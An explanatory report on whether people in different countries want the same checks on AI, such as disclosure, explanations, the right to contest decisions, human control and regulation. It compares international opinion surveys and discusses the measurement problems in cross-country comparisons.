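# How people in different societies want AI to be overseen and explained

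## What are people asking for, and what would count as a cultural difference?

In this report, artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that work out from data how to produce predictions, recommendations, text or decisions. Banks use them to score borrowers, employers to sort applicants, and welfare offices to look for fraud. Many people also use them directly as chatbots. People who deal with these systems or are affected by them often want some check on them. They may want to know that AI is in use, to hear the reasons for a decision, to challenge it, or to have a person in charge. Oversight covers all such checks, whether users, operators, outside bodies or the state carry them out. Transparency means telling people when AI is used and how it works.

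Whether people in different societies want the same checks on AI is an empirical question. It matters in practice because the same few AI models serve users in most countries, while laws stop at national borders. Answering it first requires establishing what people want when they ask for "transparency" or "oversight", and what would make a difference between two countries a *cultural* one.

### A refused loan

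A woman might ask her bank for a loan through a chat assistant on its website. The assistant collects her details, then a scoring model estimates an 81 per cent probability that she will repay and compares it with the bank's cut-off of 85 per cent. She receives a refusal within a minute. She might now want five separate things, and she could care a great deal about one and not at all about another.

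Disclosure means telling people that AI is being used or that AI made a piece of content. Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires providers to design systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. Disclosure is easy for the bank but does little for the applicant, who learns that AI was used but not why she was refused a loan.

Explanation means giving a person the reasons for a particular AI output or decision. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person significantly harmed by such a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part AI played and the main elements of the decision. The right covers systems on the Act's high-risk list, which includes credit scoring. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must provide the explanation. When a bank uses a credit-scoring model, the bank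 has this duty rather than the firm that built the model.

Contestability is the ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it reviewed and changed. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that an explanation rarely provides this. A common form of explanation is the counterfactual, such as telling a refused loan applicant that the bank would have lent to her if her income had been 300 euros a month higher. That helps with what they call recourse, where she accepts the refusal and wants to do better next year. Someone who contests the refusal instead presumes that the bank may have got it wrong.

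Their formal version shows where the bank can go wrong. Let *y* be 1 if she would repay and 0 if she would not. Given its own aims, the bank should lend exactly when *y* = 1. It cannot observe *y*, so it adopts a rule: lend if P(*Y* = 1 | *x*) > τ, where *x* is the true facts about her and τ is the cut-off. It does not know that probability either, and its files may be wrong, so it instead checks whether *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ, where *p̂* is a model's estimate of the probability and *x̃* is the facts on record. She can therefore complain either that she would have repaid, whatever her odds were, or that the true facts and the true odds put her above the cut-off. To support either complaint, she needs evidence that the bank recorded her salary wrongly, that an equally well-supported model would have approved her, or that the bank ignored a decisive fact. The counterfactual provides none of this. Freiesleben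 and colleagues show that even when she adds her own common sense about lending, such explanations reveal at most that the model errs somewhere among cases close to hers.

Scholars disagree about how much contestability covers. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines it narrowly, so that a person need only show a serious possibility of error to trigger a review. A broader definition, which Alfrink and colleagues proposed in 2023, covers the whole procedure between the people subject to decisions and the humans in control, and guarantees human intervention. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) offers a more practical test, which is whether a person can see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial review, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense. For *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed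 14 experts from European universities and public institutions, who distinguished courts from other channels of complaint, and individual challenges from collective ones. A country where consumer associations challenge banks and one where borrowers sue individually both have contestability, but of different kinds.

Human control is a person's power to approve, correct, override or stop what an AI system does. Under Article 14 of the European Commission's text, whoever oversees the system in use must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to halt it. In the example, that person is a bank employee whom the applicant will probably never meet, and who may agree with the system every time. A bank can therefore have human control without contestability, and it can also offer an excellent appeals process for decisions made without human involvement.

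Finally, outside regulation means rules and checks from a body independent of the bank, such as audits, compulsory reports, and a supervisor with the power to fine. It need not involve the applicant directly, and it protects borrowers as a group, including those who would never think of complaining.

### One word, several audiences

These safeguards serve different people. Disclosure is for the user, explanation and contestability are for the affected person, and human control is for the operator's staff. Regulation gives information and powers to the regulator and, where reports are public, information to everyone. "Transparency" can refer to most of these, and the AI Act itself uses the word in two ways. Article 50, on transparency obligations, concerns people who chat with AI systems or see AI-generated content. Article 13 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's text, which applies to credit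 scoring and similar uses from December 2027, requires systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". In credit scoring the deployer is the bank, so this requirement gives the applicant nothing. People in different countries can also mean different things by the word. Borrowers in one country may picture a letter with reasons in it, while borrowers in another may picture an inspector going through the bank's files. A poll that asks both groups whether AI should be transparent will record them as agreeing.

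Differences of this kind already appear between people with different jobs. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 400 users, builders and regulators of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. It separated on-screen features, such as labels and plain-language explanations, from governance features, such as audits and channels for redress. Users cared more than the other groups about seeing sources, while policymakers cared more about independent audits and information on training data. Of the 400 people, 121 could not say whether the tool they used had independent audits, compared with 10 to 35 for the on-screen features. People can value audits without knowing whether their tools have them, which makes outside regulation harder to ask the public about than labels.

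People who ask for the same thing can mean different things by it. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read descriptions of how an AI model should behave, written by 1,500 people from 75 countries in their own words. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, but some respondents meant cited sources, some meant expert consensus, and some meant unpopular views that they thought others were suppressing. They also cite an earlier project on AI in education, in which participants from Nigeria, Japan and Germany all wanted "accessibility", but the Nigerians meant the quality of the output, while the Japanese and Germans meant personalisation. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* compared the examples people give of what a value means in practice and found that in most cases they varied more within countries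 than between them, so it would be rash to assume that shared words usually hide national differences.

### Wanting AI and wanting it checked

Acceptance is willingness to see AI used. Demand for safeguards is stated or revealed support for disclosure, explanation, contestability, human control or regulation. The two can easily vary independently. The loan applicant may be content for a machine to score her and still insist on being able to appeal. Her neighbour may want machines out of banking altogether and have no interest in having their decisions explained.

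Research on public attitudes often blurs the distinction between what people think of AI and what they want done about it. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* and complain that researchers use perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust interchangeably. The word "trust" appeared more than a hundred times per paper on average, though only about a tenth of the papers were specifically about it. A finding that people in one country trust AI more than people in another therefore doesn't show what either group wants done about AI.

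Trust may reduce people's demand for safeguards, or it may depend on those safeguards. People who believe a bank is honest and competent may see little reason to pay for inspectors. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) found this pattern for government regulation in general: countries with less trust had more of it. In the paper's model, distrust makes people want regulation even when they know their government is corrupt, and regulation in turn discourages trust from forming. But a trusting public may want the same safeguards as a suspicious one, because the safeguards may be the reason for its trust. For example, a borrower who trusts her bank because she can complain to an ombudsman would want to keep the ombudsman.

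Recent data on AI do not settle which view is right. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found that neither trust in government nor trust in technology firms predicted whether a person thought AI needed regulation. In a US survey, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, found that support for regulation was higher among people who trusted the government and lower among people who trusted AI companies or AI itself. The results probably differ partly because the questions did. The American questions were about slowing AI down or banning some of it, which is much more specific than whether AI "requires regulation". The American result also suggests that "trust" is too broad a term here, because people who trust AI companies see less need for a regulator, while people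 who trust the government expect one to be useful.

### Countries and cultures

Geert Hofstede, the Dutch psychologist whose work on national values shaped the field, defined culture as "the collective programming of the mind" that sets one group apart from another. The group doesn't have to be a nation. According to *Cultures and Persons*, researchers compare nations for purely pragmatic reasons, because pollsters already average their data by country and figures for wealth and inequality are also available by country. Even national comparisons are scarce in work on AI. Of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 10.4 per cent covered several countries, while 28.3 per cent dealt with the United States.

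Two sources suggest that people's values vary much more within countries than between them. NC State, the American university, summarises a pooled analysis of work-related values in which about 80 per cent of the variation lay within countries. The figure was 79.2 per cent for power distance, the degree to which people in a society accept that power is unequally shared. *A New Way to Look at the Data* reports an even larger difference for values and personality traits, with 9 to 15 times as much variation within countries as between them.

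Countries can differ substantially even when only a small share of the variation lies between them. Suppose scores on power distance follow a bell curve of equal width in every country, and take two countries, one a standard deviation above the average country and one a standard deviation below. With 20.8 per cent of the variation between countries, their means lie about one within-country standard deviation apart, which most researchers would call a large effect. Yet if one person is picked at random from each, the person from the "low" country will have the higher score nearly a quarter of the time. The national averages do differ, but they are a poor guide to any particular borrower. Individual answers also contain a good deal of noise, which inflates the share of variation within countries. None of these figures concerns AI. Views on appeals against a bank might vary more by country than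 values do, if only because everyone in a country lives under the same banking law.

That last possibility points to the other problem with comparing countries, which is that they differ in more than culture. They also differ in income, schooling, news coverage of AI, and whether the courts work. Another difference is legal culture, the shared habits and expectations about who may demand reasons, from whom, and through which institution. For example, people who have had a banking ombudsman for decades know what to ask for. If Germans and Indians wanted different things from the bank, any of these differences might be the cause, and we couldn't attribute the gap to culture until someone had ruled out the other explanations.

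### Three patterns the evidence could show

Suppose researchers put the loan case to people in two countries. Leaving aside chance and bad measurement, they could find any of the following.

1. **Same demands.** People in both countries want the same safeguards and put them in the same order.
2. **Different ranking.** People in both countries want all the safeguards, but when they can have only one, most in the first country take the letter of reasons and most in the second take the official with a veto.
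3. **Different demands.** Many people in one country do not want the letter even at no cost, or want the reasons to go to somebody else, such as a regulator or an association that acts for borrowers.

The pattern could differ from one safeguard to another. For example, people in two societies could agree entirely on disclosure but disagree about who should hear an appeal.

People rate nearly every safeguard highly when asked about each one separately, so these ratings will not show whether groups have the same demands or rank them differently. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, every one of 13 features averaged between 3.97 and 4.75 out of 5 in every group. To see a ranking, researchers have to make people give something up. To detect different demands, they need questions that specify who should get the explanation ("should the bank tell *you* why?"), a real option to decline, and some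 answers in people's own words. They also need measurement invariance, which means that a question measures the same thing on the same scale in every group compared. Without it, response style, a habit of agreeing or choosing the middle answer whatever the question, can be mistaken for an opinion.

Calling the result cultural requires still more evidence. Researchers would want data on several groups within each country, and on each person's income, education and experience of institutions. The best evidence would come from comparing people who share a culture but live under different laws, or who live under the same laws but have different cultures. Statistical adjustment is a weaker substitute, and it can overcorrect. A country's laws are partly a product of its culture, so removing the effect of the laws may also remove some of the effect of culture.

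No existing source of evidence meets all these conditions. Four kinds bear on the question, and each fails differently.

Opinion surveys, which make up nearly 60 per cent of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, can show how many people say they favour a safeguard, but not what they would give up for it. Choice experiments, in which people choose between options with different features, can show how much each feature matters to them. However, they cover only the features the researchers included, and the options are usually hypothetical. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment varied the aim of regulation, who regulates and at what level, so it cannot show whether people value an explanation more than an appeal. Psychological studies can isolate what makes people accept or reject a machine's decision, but their participants seldom represent the world's population, and *Methodological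 concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* describes the United States as vastly over-represented in the field. Comparing laws can show what someone refused a loan may demand and from whom, but not whether the public wanted that right, because laws also reflect pressure from banks, treaty obligations and earlier governments' legislation.

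## Do majorities everywhere want AI to be disclosed, regulated and correctable?

In almost every country where pollsters have asked, most people want companies to disclose their use of AI, think AI needs regulation, and would trust a system more if a human could correct it. The only exception in the two largest surveys is India, where support falls slightly short of a majority, and only on regulation. It is less clear how much these majorities prove, because respondents were mostly agreeing with sensible statements without having to accept any trade-off, and the surveys leave out most of the world's countries.

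The polling company Ipsos interviewed 23,532 adults in 32 countries, mostly online, in March and April 2026 for its AI Monitor 2026. The other large survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered 48,340 adults in 47 countries, online, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The team was based at the University of Melbourne and partly funded by KPMG, the audit and consulting firm. It recruited between 1,001 and 1,098 people in each country from commercial research panels, chosen to match the adult population on age, gender and region. Translators put the questions into each country's main languages, and other translators put them back into English to check the translations.

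### Disclosure

Ipsos asked people whether they agreed that products and services using AI "should have to disclose that use", a statement that also appears in the earlier rounds charted in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). An average of 80 per cent agreed across the 32 countries, ranging from 68 per cent in Japan to 91 per cent in Indonesia. China (86 per cent) and the United States (82 per cent) have very different governments and AI laws, but their results differed by only four points, little more than chance could produce with samples of this size.

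About half of the people who support disclosure do not support it strongly. In the 2025 round, which covered 30 countries, 79 per cent agreed with disclosure, including 40 per cent who agreed strongly, according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*.

Gillespie and colleagues also asked about a different kind of disclosure, the labelling of content. Of their respondents, 86 per cent agreed that news and social media companies need to make sure people can detect AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The motive seems to be fear of being fooled, since 70 per cent also said they found it hard to trust online information because they could not tell whether it was real. Dutch respondents had a similar worry about chatbots. In the University of Amsterdam's *There is a mismatch between what governments decide on AI regulation* (2025), Sophie Morosoli,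 a researcher there, describes a representative survey of the Netherlands in which people's biggest worries about generative AI were that it could make them think they were dealing with a human and that its training data put their privacy at risk.

Disclosure would also inform many people who do not know that services they use rely on AI. In the Melbourne survey, 90 per cent of respondents used social media, but 47 per cent did not realise that it relies on AI.

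All of this concerns things that people use or look at. But a borrower whose bank runs a scoring model in the background never sees the model and may not think of it as a product or service. The 80 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that people want labels on chatbots and AI products, but much weaker evidence that they want notice whenever an organisation uses AI to decide something about them.

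### Regulation

Gillespie and colleagues asked people whether they agreed that "Regulation of AI is needed". They randomly assigned each respondent one of four versions, about AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare or AI in hiring and promotion, so the results average over quite different uses. Overall, 70 per cent agreed, including those who only "somewhat" agreed, while 17 per cent disagreed and 13 per cent were unsure. Agreement was highest in Finland, at 86 per cent, and lowest in India, at 48 per cent, followed by the United Arab Emirates, at 57 per cent.

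India's 48 per cent comes from about a thousand respondents, so it is too close to half to show whether the true figure is above or below it. The Indian sample was also unusually well educated, with 87 per cent holding a university degree, compared with 31 per cent of the German sample. The researchers say that online respondents in emerging economies tend to be better educated, younger, richer and more urban than the population. Differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education, which supports the comparison, but the survey still leaves out people who are not online. The 70 per cent average counts every country about equally, though India has roughly a thousand times as many inhabitants as Estonia, so it is not the share of the world's people who want regulation.

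The word "needed" is ambiguous too. A person who is happy with the existing rules might agree, because rules are necessary, or disagree, because no more are necessary. This matters most in India, where 73 per cent of respondents considered existing safeguards adequate, the highest share in any of the 47 countries. The survey also asked whether there was already too much regulation of AI. Majorities said so in only four countries: India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. In the last three, most people also said that AI needs regulation. Someone could consistently hold both views, for example by wanting a few strict rules in place of many petty ones. But few respondents can have had particular rules in mind, because 83 per cent of people across the 47 countries knew of no law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country. Even in China, the best-informed country, about half knew of none.

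Majorities also approved of five kinds of regulation. Support was 69 per cent for regulation by government and existing regulators, 71 per cent for joint regulation by government and industry, and 76 per cent for international law. Regulation by the industry that makes or uses AI got 65 per cent, and a dedicated independent regulator got 64 per cent. These last two figures are nearly the same, although self-regulation and independent oversight are very different. Respondents could approve of all five, so the figures don't show which kind they preferred.

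Some polls instead make people choose between regulation and an alternative, and the results depend heavily on the alternative. Euronews (2025) reports a poll in seven EU countries that set regulation against letting new technology develop freely "even if this means that the industry is less regulated". Only 11 to 20 per cent preferred free development, and support for greater regulation was highest in Spain, at 73 per cent. But when Ipsos (2026) polled about 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google in September and October 2025, 58 per cent preferred advancing science through AI innovation, while 41 per cent preferred using regulation to protect industries that AI might affect.

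Differences between the countries surveyed explain some of that contrast, but the wording probably explains more. Google, which has an obvious interest in the answer, asked people to weigh scientific progress against protecting *industries*. Many people want protection from unfair loan decisions but don't want to protect industries from competition, and the question gave them no way to say so.

AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports a survey on what people want AI regulation to protect. In April 2025, researchers at AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, surveyed 6,961 people aged 18 to 70 online in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. They asked: "Which aspects of life should AI regulation protect? Choose your top three aspects." Because people could choose only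 three, the answers amount to a ranking.

Human rights came first in all six countries. Economic well-being came next in Brazil, Japan, South Africa and the United States, while Danes and the Dutch put national security ahead of it. The countries differed more on lower-ranked priorities. The environment was central for Brazilians, while Danes and the Dutch cared more about protecting their relationships with other people. Technological innovation was most popular in Japan, South Africa and the United States. Religious beliefs and local traditions came last overall, though Brazilians, South Africans and Americans chose them more often than people in the other countries did.

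Agreement at the top of the list is impressive across six such different countries, but "human rights" is also the broadest item, and respondents may have had different rights in mind. When asked about six statements on how to regulate AI, the same respondents did not want technology companies to develop it without government restrictions, and they wanted government to decide when AI is safe. They also wanted regulation only for high-risk systems, which limits their support considerably. A question about whether AI needs regulation would not have revealed that limit.

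### Correction and other checks

The largest source on whether people want AI to be correctable is the Melbourne survey, in which respondents said whether each of eight "assurance mechanisms" would make them more willing to trust an AI system.

| Measure | Share more willing to trust the system |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| Someone monitors accuracy and reliability | 84% |
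| Organisations train their staff in safe and responsible use | 84% |
| Humans can intervene to correct, override or challenge output | 84% |
| Laws, regulations or policies govern responsible use | 84% |
| The system follows international AI standards | 83% |
| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
| An independent third party vouches for the system | 74% |

The average across the eight measures was 83 per cent, ranging from 69 per cent in Japan to 89 per cent in Türkiye and Nigeria. Only independent assurance stood apart from the rest, with the lowest score. Perhaps people do not know who would provide it, or doubt that the provider would be independent. An audit firm helped pay for the survey, and this measure is the closest to an audit firm's business, so its low score is some reassurance that the funding did not bias the results.

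The item on human intervention is the one relevant to the refused loan. It combines human control ("correct", "override") with what may be contestability ("challenge"). Respondents who cared only about appeals would have agreed with it, as would those who cared only about a staff veto, so the 84 per cent measures support for human involvement of some kind.

The question itself is also a problem, because Gillespie and colleagues asked what would make people more willing to *trust* AI, not what they want. Someone who will never trust a machine with a loan decision may answer no to all eight measures and still think banks should have every one of them. Japan's low figure could partly reflect such people, since only 28 per cent of Japanese respondents were willing to trust AI. Conversely, a person may agree that staff training would be reassuring without caring much whether it happens.

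Indians were the least convinced that AI needs regulation, at 48 per cent, but that doesn't mean they are indifferent to safeguards. In the 17 countries that the Melbourne team had also surveyed in 2022, India gave the assurance measures the highest average score, 6.1 out of 7, and Japan gave them the lowest, 5.0. A general habit of agreeing can't explain India's high score by itself, because it would have raised support for regulation too. Indians may want checks but be content for companies to provide them, or they may think that the law already does enough.

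AlgoSoc came closer to asking about contestability. Its respondents strongly agreed that users should have the right to complain if a system does not respect their rights and interests, and the researchers found no notable differences between the six countries, including Japan. That is another reason not to read too much into Japan's low score on assurance. The statement still falls short of contestability, because it covers users rather than everyone affected by a decision and does not mention a review.

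### Enthusiasm varies more than demand for checks

The two large surveys put both kinds of question to the same people, and countries differed much more in what they thought of AI than in what safeguards they favoured. In the Ipsos AI Monitor 2026, the gap between the lowest and highest countries was 23 percentage points for support for disclosure, 57 for the share who said that AI products excited them, and 48 for the share who trusted that companies using AI would protect their data. The Melbourne data show a similar pattern.

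| Statement or measure | Survey | Lowest country | Highest country | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance measures would increase trust | Gillespie and colleagues | 69% | 89% | 20 | 3.6 |
| Companies should have to disclose AI use | Ipsos AI Monitor 2026 | 68% | 91% | 23 | 4.8 |
| AI needs regulation | Gillespie and colleagues | 48% | 86% | 38 | 6.7 |
| Companies using AI will protect my data | Ipsos AI Monitor 2026 | 26% | 74% | 48 | 8.1 |
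| Willing to trust AI | Gillespie and colleagues | 25% | 79% | 54 | 11.3 |
| AI products make me excited | Ipsos AI Monitor 2026 | 26% | 83% | 57 | 13.9 |

The last column compares countries by odds, which are the share of people who agree divided by the share who do not. Odds have no upper limit, but percentages do. If the average is already 80 per cent, no country can be more than 20 points above it, and this accounts for some of the narrowness of the disclosure figures. In Indonesia about 10.1 people favoured disclosure for each person who did not, and in Japan about 2.1, so Indonesia's odds were 4.8 times Japan's. The same calculation for excitement gives a ratio of 13.9. Measured this way, the difference between the two kinds of question shrinks in some cases, but all three questions about safeguards still divide countries less than any of the three about liking or trusting AI.

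The gap between the highest and lowest levels of support depends on only two countries, so a single outlier can widen it. Without India, support for regulation would range from 57 to 86 per cent, and the odds ratio would fall from 6.7 to 4.6, about the same as for disclosure.

Countries that are keen on AI can also want strong safeguards. Nigeria had the highest willingness to trust AI, at 79 per cent, and tied for the highest score on assurance measures. Indonesia, which Ipsos listed in 2025 among the countries most excited about AI, had the highest support for disclosure. The results on regulation are more mixed. Finns trusted AI least and were the most likely to say it needs regulation, while Indians, with the second-highest trust, were the least likely. But Euronews reports that half of Spaniards expected AI to be generally good for economic growth in Europe, compared with 22 per cent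 of the French, and Spain was the country most in favour of more regulation.

Changes over time also suggest that trust in AI and support for safeguards can move separately. In the 17 countries with data for both years, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52 per cent in 2022 to 43 per cent in 2024, while the share who thought AI needs regulation stayed at 71 per cent. The share who said assurance measures would make them more willing to trust AI rose from 72 to 80 per cent. Each survey used a new sample, so the results can't show that any individual lost trust and began to want safeguards.

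The narrow gaps between countries do not show that people everywhere want safeguards equally. The gaps are smallest for the assurance measures and disclosure, which also sound the most harmless. Countries are more divided on regulation, which has recognisable drawbacks and opponents.

### Countries and safeguards missing from the surveys

Three of the 47 countries in the Melbourne survey are in Africa: Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. AlgoSoc covered South Africa, as did Lundgren and Tallberg. A larger survey for the Saudi-based FII Institute reached 61,316 people in 32 countries, including Ghana, in August and September 2025. TechCabal's *AI optimism is sky-high in Africa* reported its finding that 92 per cent of Nigerians and Ghanaians said AI mattered in their daily lives. But as the Melbourne figures for Nigeria show, such enthusiasm is a poor guide to whether Ghanaians want AI disclosed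 or their banks open to challenge.

Afrobarometer, the main survey organisation covering Africa, has begun to ask about digital life. Its *Africans are increasingly online* (2026) describes a telephone survey in seven countries about internet use and online safety. Asunka and English, in *Connected and Concerned*, report that 52 per cent of internet users in the seven countries were concerned about the security of their personal information, and that only 32 per cent of respondents felt at least somewhat familiar with the tools and skills for protecting it. Asunka and English present no findings on whether people want safeguards on AI, though people with these worries might well want them.

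Latin America is better covered. The Melbourne survey included Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico. Ipsos also ran a regional poll for Luminate, a philanthropic foundation, in which 54 per cent of respondents opposed using AI to make decisions in the courts. The figure for Colombia was 52 per cent. Luminate reports that opposition to AI in public services was particularly strong in Argentina. It interprets the results as a preference for human judgement in decisions that directly affect people's lives, but they may equally show low acceptance of AI in court. Someone who wants no AI there at all and someone who would accept it if a judge had the last word could both have said they were opposed.

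In the Arab world, the Melbourne survey covered only Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The last two are rich Gulf monarchies, and the Egyptian sample was more urban than the country's population. Good surveys cover many of the countries it missed. Arab Center Washington DC's *Arab Opinion Index 2025* used random samples in 15 Arab countries, 13 of which are absent from the Melbourne study, including Algeria, Iraq, Morocco and Sudan. Arab Barometer planned face-to-face interviews with more than 10,000 people in eight countries for its ninth wave, but AI is not among its listed topics. The Arab Opinion Index's closest material to AI is on social media. *Social Media Use, Trust, and Surveillance in the Arab Region* describes growing concern about censorship and control of information. People with that concern may take a question about whether "AI should be regulated" to mean giving the state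 more power over what they read, so a pollster would need to specify who would do the regulating and for what purpose.

The Melbourne survey also left out Indonesia, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Ethiopia, which together have several hundred million people, and it included none of the world's poorest countries. Ipsos asked Indonesians about disclosure, but not about human correction or accountability.

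Surveys cover the safeguards as unevenly as they cover the countries. There are figures on disclosure and regulation for dozens of countries, but human control is covered that widely only in combination with the power to challenge. On contestability alone, there is little beyond AlgoSoc's six-country data on the right to complain. Someone refused a loan might well want the bank's reasons more than any of the safeguards these surveys cover, but explanation is absent from the Ipsos disclosure statement, the eight assurance measures and AlgoSoc's six statements on regulation.

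## Can a percentage from one country be compared with one from another?

Percentages from different countries can be compared only roughly. A survey percentage depends on what people think, but also on how they use the answer scale, what the words mean in their language, and who took part. These other factors could easily raise or lower a country's figure by ten points. Countries' figures on disclosure spanned 23 points, so their order is weak evidence that some publics want disclosure more than others. Finns and Indians differ by 50 points on whether existing rules are adequate, and such errors probably don't explain the whole gap.

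### Habits of answering

Some people tend to agree with any statement a pollster gives them. Where this is common, support looks high both for every safeguard and for every argument against safeguards. Other people prefer the ends of the scale, which makes opinion look more intense and can shift a country's average score. It hardly changes the total who agree, because "agree" and "strongly agree" both count. People who favour the midpoint reduce both the share who agree and the share who disagree.

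Asking people about two opposite feelings is a rough way to check whether they tend to agree with any statement. For example, Ipsos (2026) asked people in Asia and the Pacific whether AI products made them excited and whether the products made them nervous.

| Country | Excited | Nervous | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 79% | 63% | +16 |
| Thailand | 77% | 61% | +16 |
| Malaysia | 71% | 53% | +18 |
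| Singapore | 61% | 58% | +3 |
| New Zealand | 40% | 65% | −25 |
| Australia | 36% | 67% | −31 |

Anything that raises both answers equally cancels out in the last column. Indians were 8 points more excited than Malaysians but also 10 points more nervous, so a stronger habit of agreeing could account for both gaps, though not for the contrast with Australia. The subtraction loses real information, since a person can be both very excited and very nervous. For disclosure, the opposite statement would be that companies may use AI without telling anyone. If many people in a country agreed with both statements, its high support for disclosure would mean little.

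Differences in how readily people say yes to survey statements distort comparisons between countries most when almost nobody objects to the statement. If people everywhere want disclosure about equally, a ranking of countries by support for disclosure mostly reflects how readily people in each country say yes.

People also judge themselves against their compatriots, which psychologists call the reference-group effect. Gillespie and colleagues asked respondents to place their household on a ten-point scale from the lowest income group to the highest. An Indian and a Norwegian who both choose 8 may have very different incomes. The same effect may influence how people rate their knowledge of AI. Of the 47 countries, Japanese respondents rated their knowledge lowest, at 2.0 out of 5, and Indians rated theirs highest, at 3.5. But in *How People Around the World View AI*, a 25-country study for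 the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) asked how much people had heard or read about AI. In Japan 53 per cent said "a lot", the highest share of any country in the study, compared with only 14 per cent in India. Japanese people may feel ignorant because those around them are well informed, or they may just be modest. The effect could also affect judgements about regulation, because a Finn may compare the rules on AI with other Finnish laws and an Indian with other Indian ones.

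### Translation

Translation can change the meaning of a survey question without anyone noticing. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, is titled *contrôle humain* in French, *menschliche Aufsicht* in German and *sorveglianza umana* in Italian. *Contrôle* can mean inspection as well as control, *Aufsicht* can refer to a supervisory authority, and *sorveglianza* is also an ordinary word for surveillance. All three titles are official, but a pollster who used them might get answers about three different things. "Transparency" is easier to translate, but the translated word doesn't specify who is supposed to see what.

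Researchers usually check a translated questionnaire by translating it back into the original language, as the Melbourne team did. Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025) abandoned back-translation when they prepared a Polish version of a questionnaire on AI, because a literal translation can pass this check without conveying the original meaning. Instead, two psychologists, one of them also a professional translator, translated the questions separately, and the team then agreed on the best version.

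### Who takes part, and what they dare to say

Online panels miss far more poor, rural and offline people in some countries than in others. The Pew study interviewed adults in India face to face and found that fewer than half had heard even a little about AI. About a quarter didn't say whether AI made them concerned or excited. The Melbourne survey's Indian sample was mostly graduates, so it can't represent those people. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025), which compares the Melbourne team's country averages with democracy scores, warns that selection into the panels may differ between countries.

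This selection probably affects opinions on regulation. In the Melbourne data, 54 per cent of people who put themselves in the high-income group thought AI needs regulation, compared with 72 to 75 per cent of the other income groups. Existing rules seemed sufficient to 69 per cent of the high-income group and 28 per cent of the low-income group. If the same holds within India, a prosperous panel makes Indians look more satisfied with the rules than they are. The researchers' check for differences between samples covered age and education but not income. However, they pooled all 47 countries for the income comparison, so it may partly reflect national differences, for example if Indians placed themselves in the high group more often than Finns did.

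Having too few older people in a sample matters less. Slovenia had one of the worst shortfalls, with over-65s making up 11 per cent of the sample when the team expected 27. But support for regulation was 18 points higher in the oldest group than in the youngest, so correcting the shortfall would raise Slovenia's figure by three points at most.

Respondents may also hold back criticism of their government. This is more likely to affect answers about whether AI laws are adequate than answers about whether chatbots should be labelled, because calling a law inadequate criticises whoever made it. Between 67 and 69 per cent of people in China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt considered existing safeguards adequate, compared with 54 per cent in Brazil, the next country down. Fear could have inflated those four figures, but it can't fully explain high satisfaction, because the figures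 were even higher in India and Nigeria, where opposition parties compete in elections.

A list experiment can test for such fear. Researchers give half the respondents four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same four plus "the government does too little to control AI". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.4, about 40 per cent agree with the added statement, though no individual has admitted it. If only 20 per cent agree when asked openly, the 20-point gap suggests that some people are concealing their views.

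### What has to be equal before averages can be compared

Measurement invariance, the condition that a question works the same way in every group, has several levels. To test them, researchers ask several questions about one attitude and assume that each answer follows this equation:

*x* = ν + λη + ε

Here *x* is a person's answer to one question, and η is the strength of the attitude behind it, such as how much the person wants checks on AI. The loading, λ, is how much the answer rises when the attitude strengthens by one unit. The intercept, ν, is the expected answer from someone whose η is zero, and ε is random error. The errors cancel out across a large sample, so a country's average answer is ν plus λ times its average attitude.

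| Level | What must be the same in each country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The structure: the same questions reflect the same attitude | Whether the attitude takes the same form |
| Metric | The structure and the loadings, λ | How strongly the attitude is related to other things, such as trust in government |
| Scalar | The structure, the loadings and the intercepts, ν | Average levels of the attitude |

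Ranking countries requires equal intercepts. Suppose people in two countries want safeguards equally, but the translated statement sounds milder in one of them, which raises the intercept, ν, by 0.6 on a seven-point scale. The average answers might then be 5.0 and 5.6. If answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, about 63 per cent of people in one country and 77 per cent in the other will agree, so pollsters would report a 14-point gap even though opinion is the same in both.

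Researchers can't run this test on a single question, such as the Ipsos statement on disclosure or the Melbourne statement that AI needs regulation, because one average can't separate the intercept from the attitude. Passing the test also doesn't rule out a habit of agreeing with statements. If that habit raises every answer by about the same amount, the result looks the same as a stronger attitude. To tell the two apart, researchers need some statements worded the opposite way.

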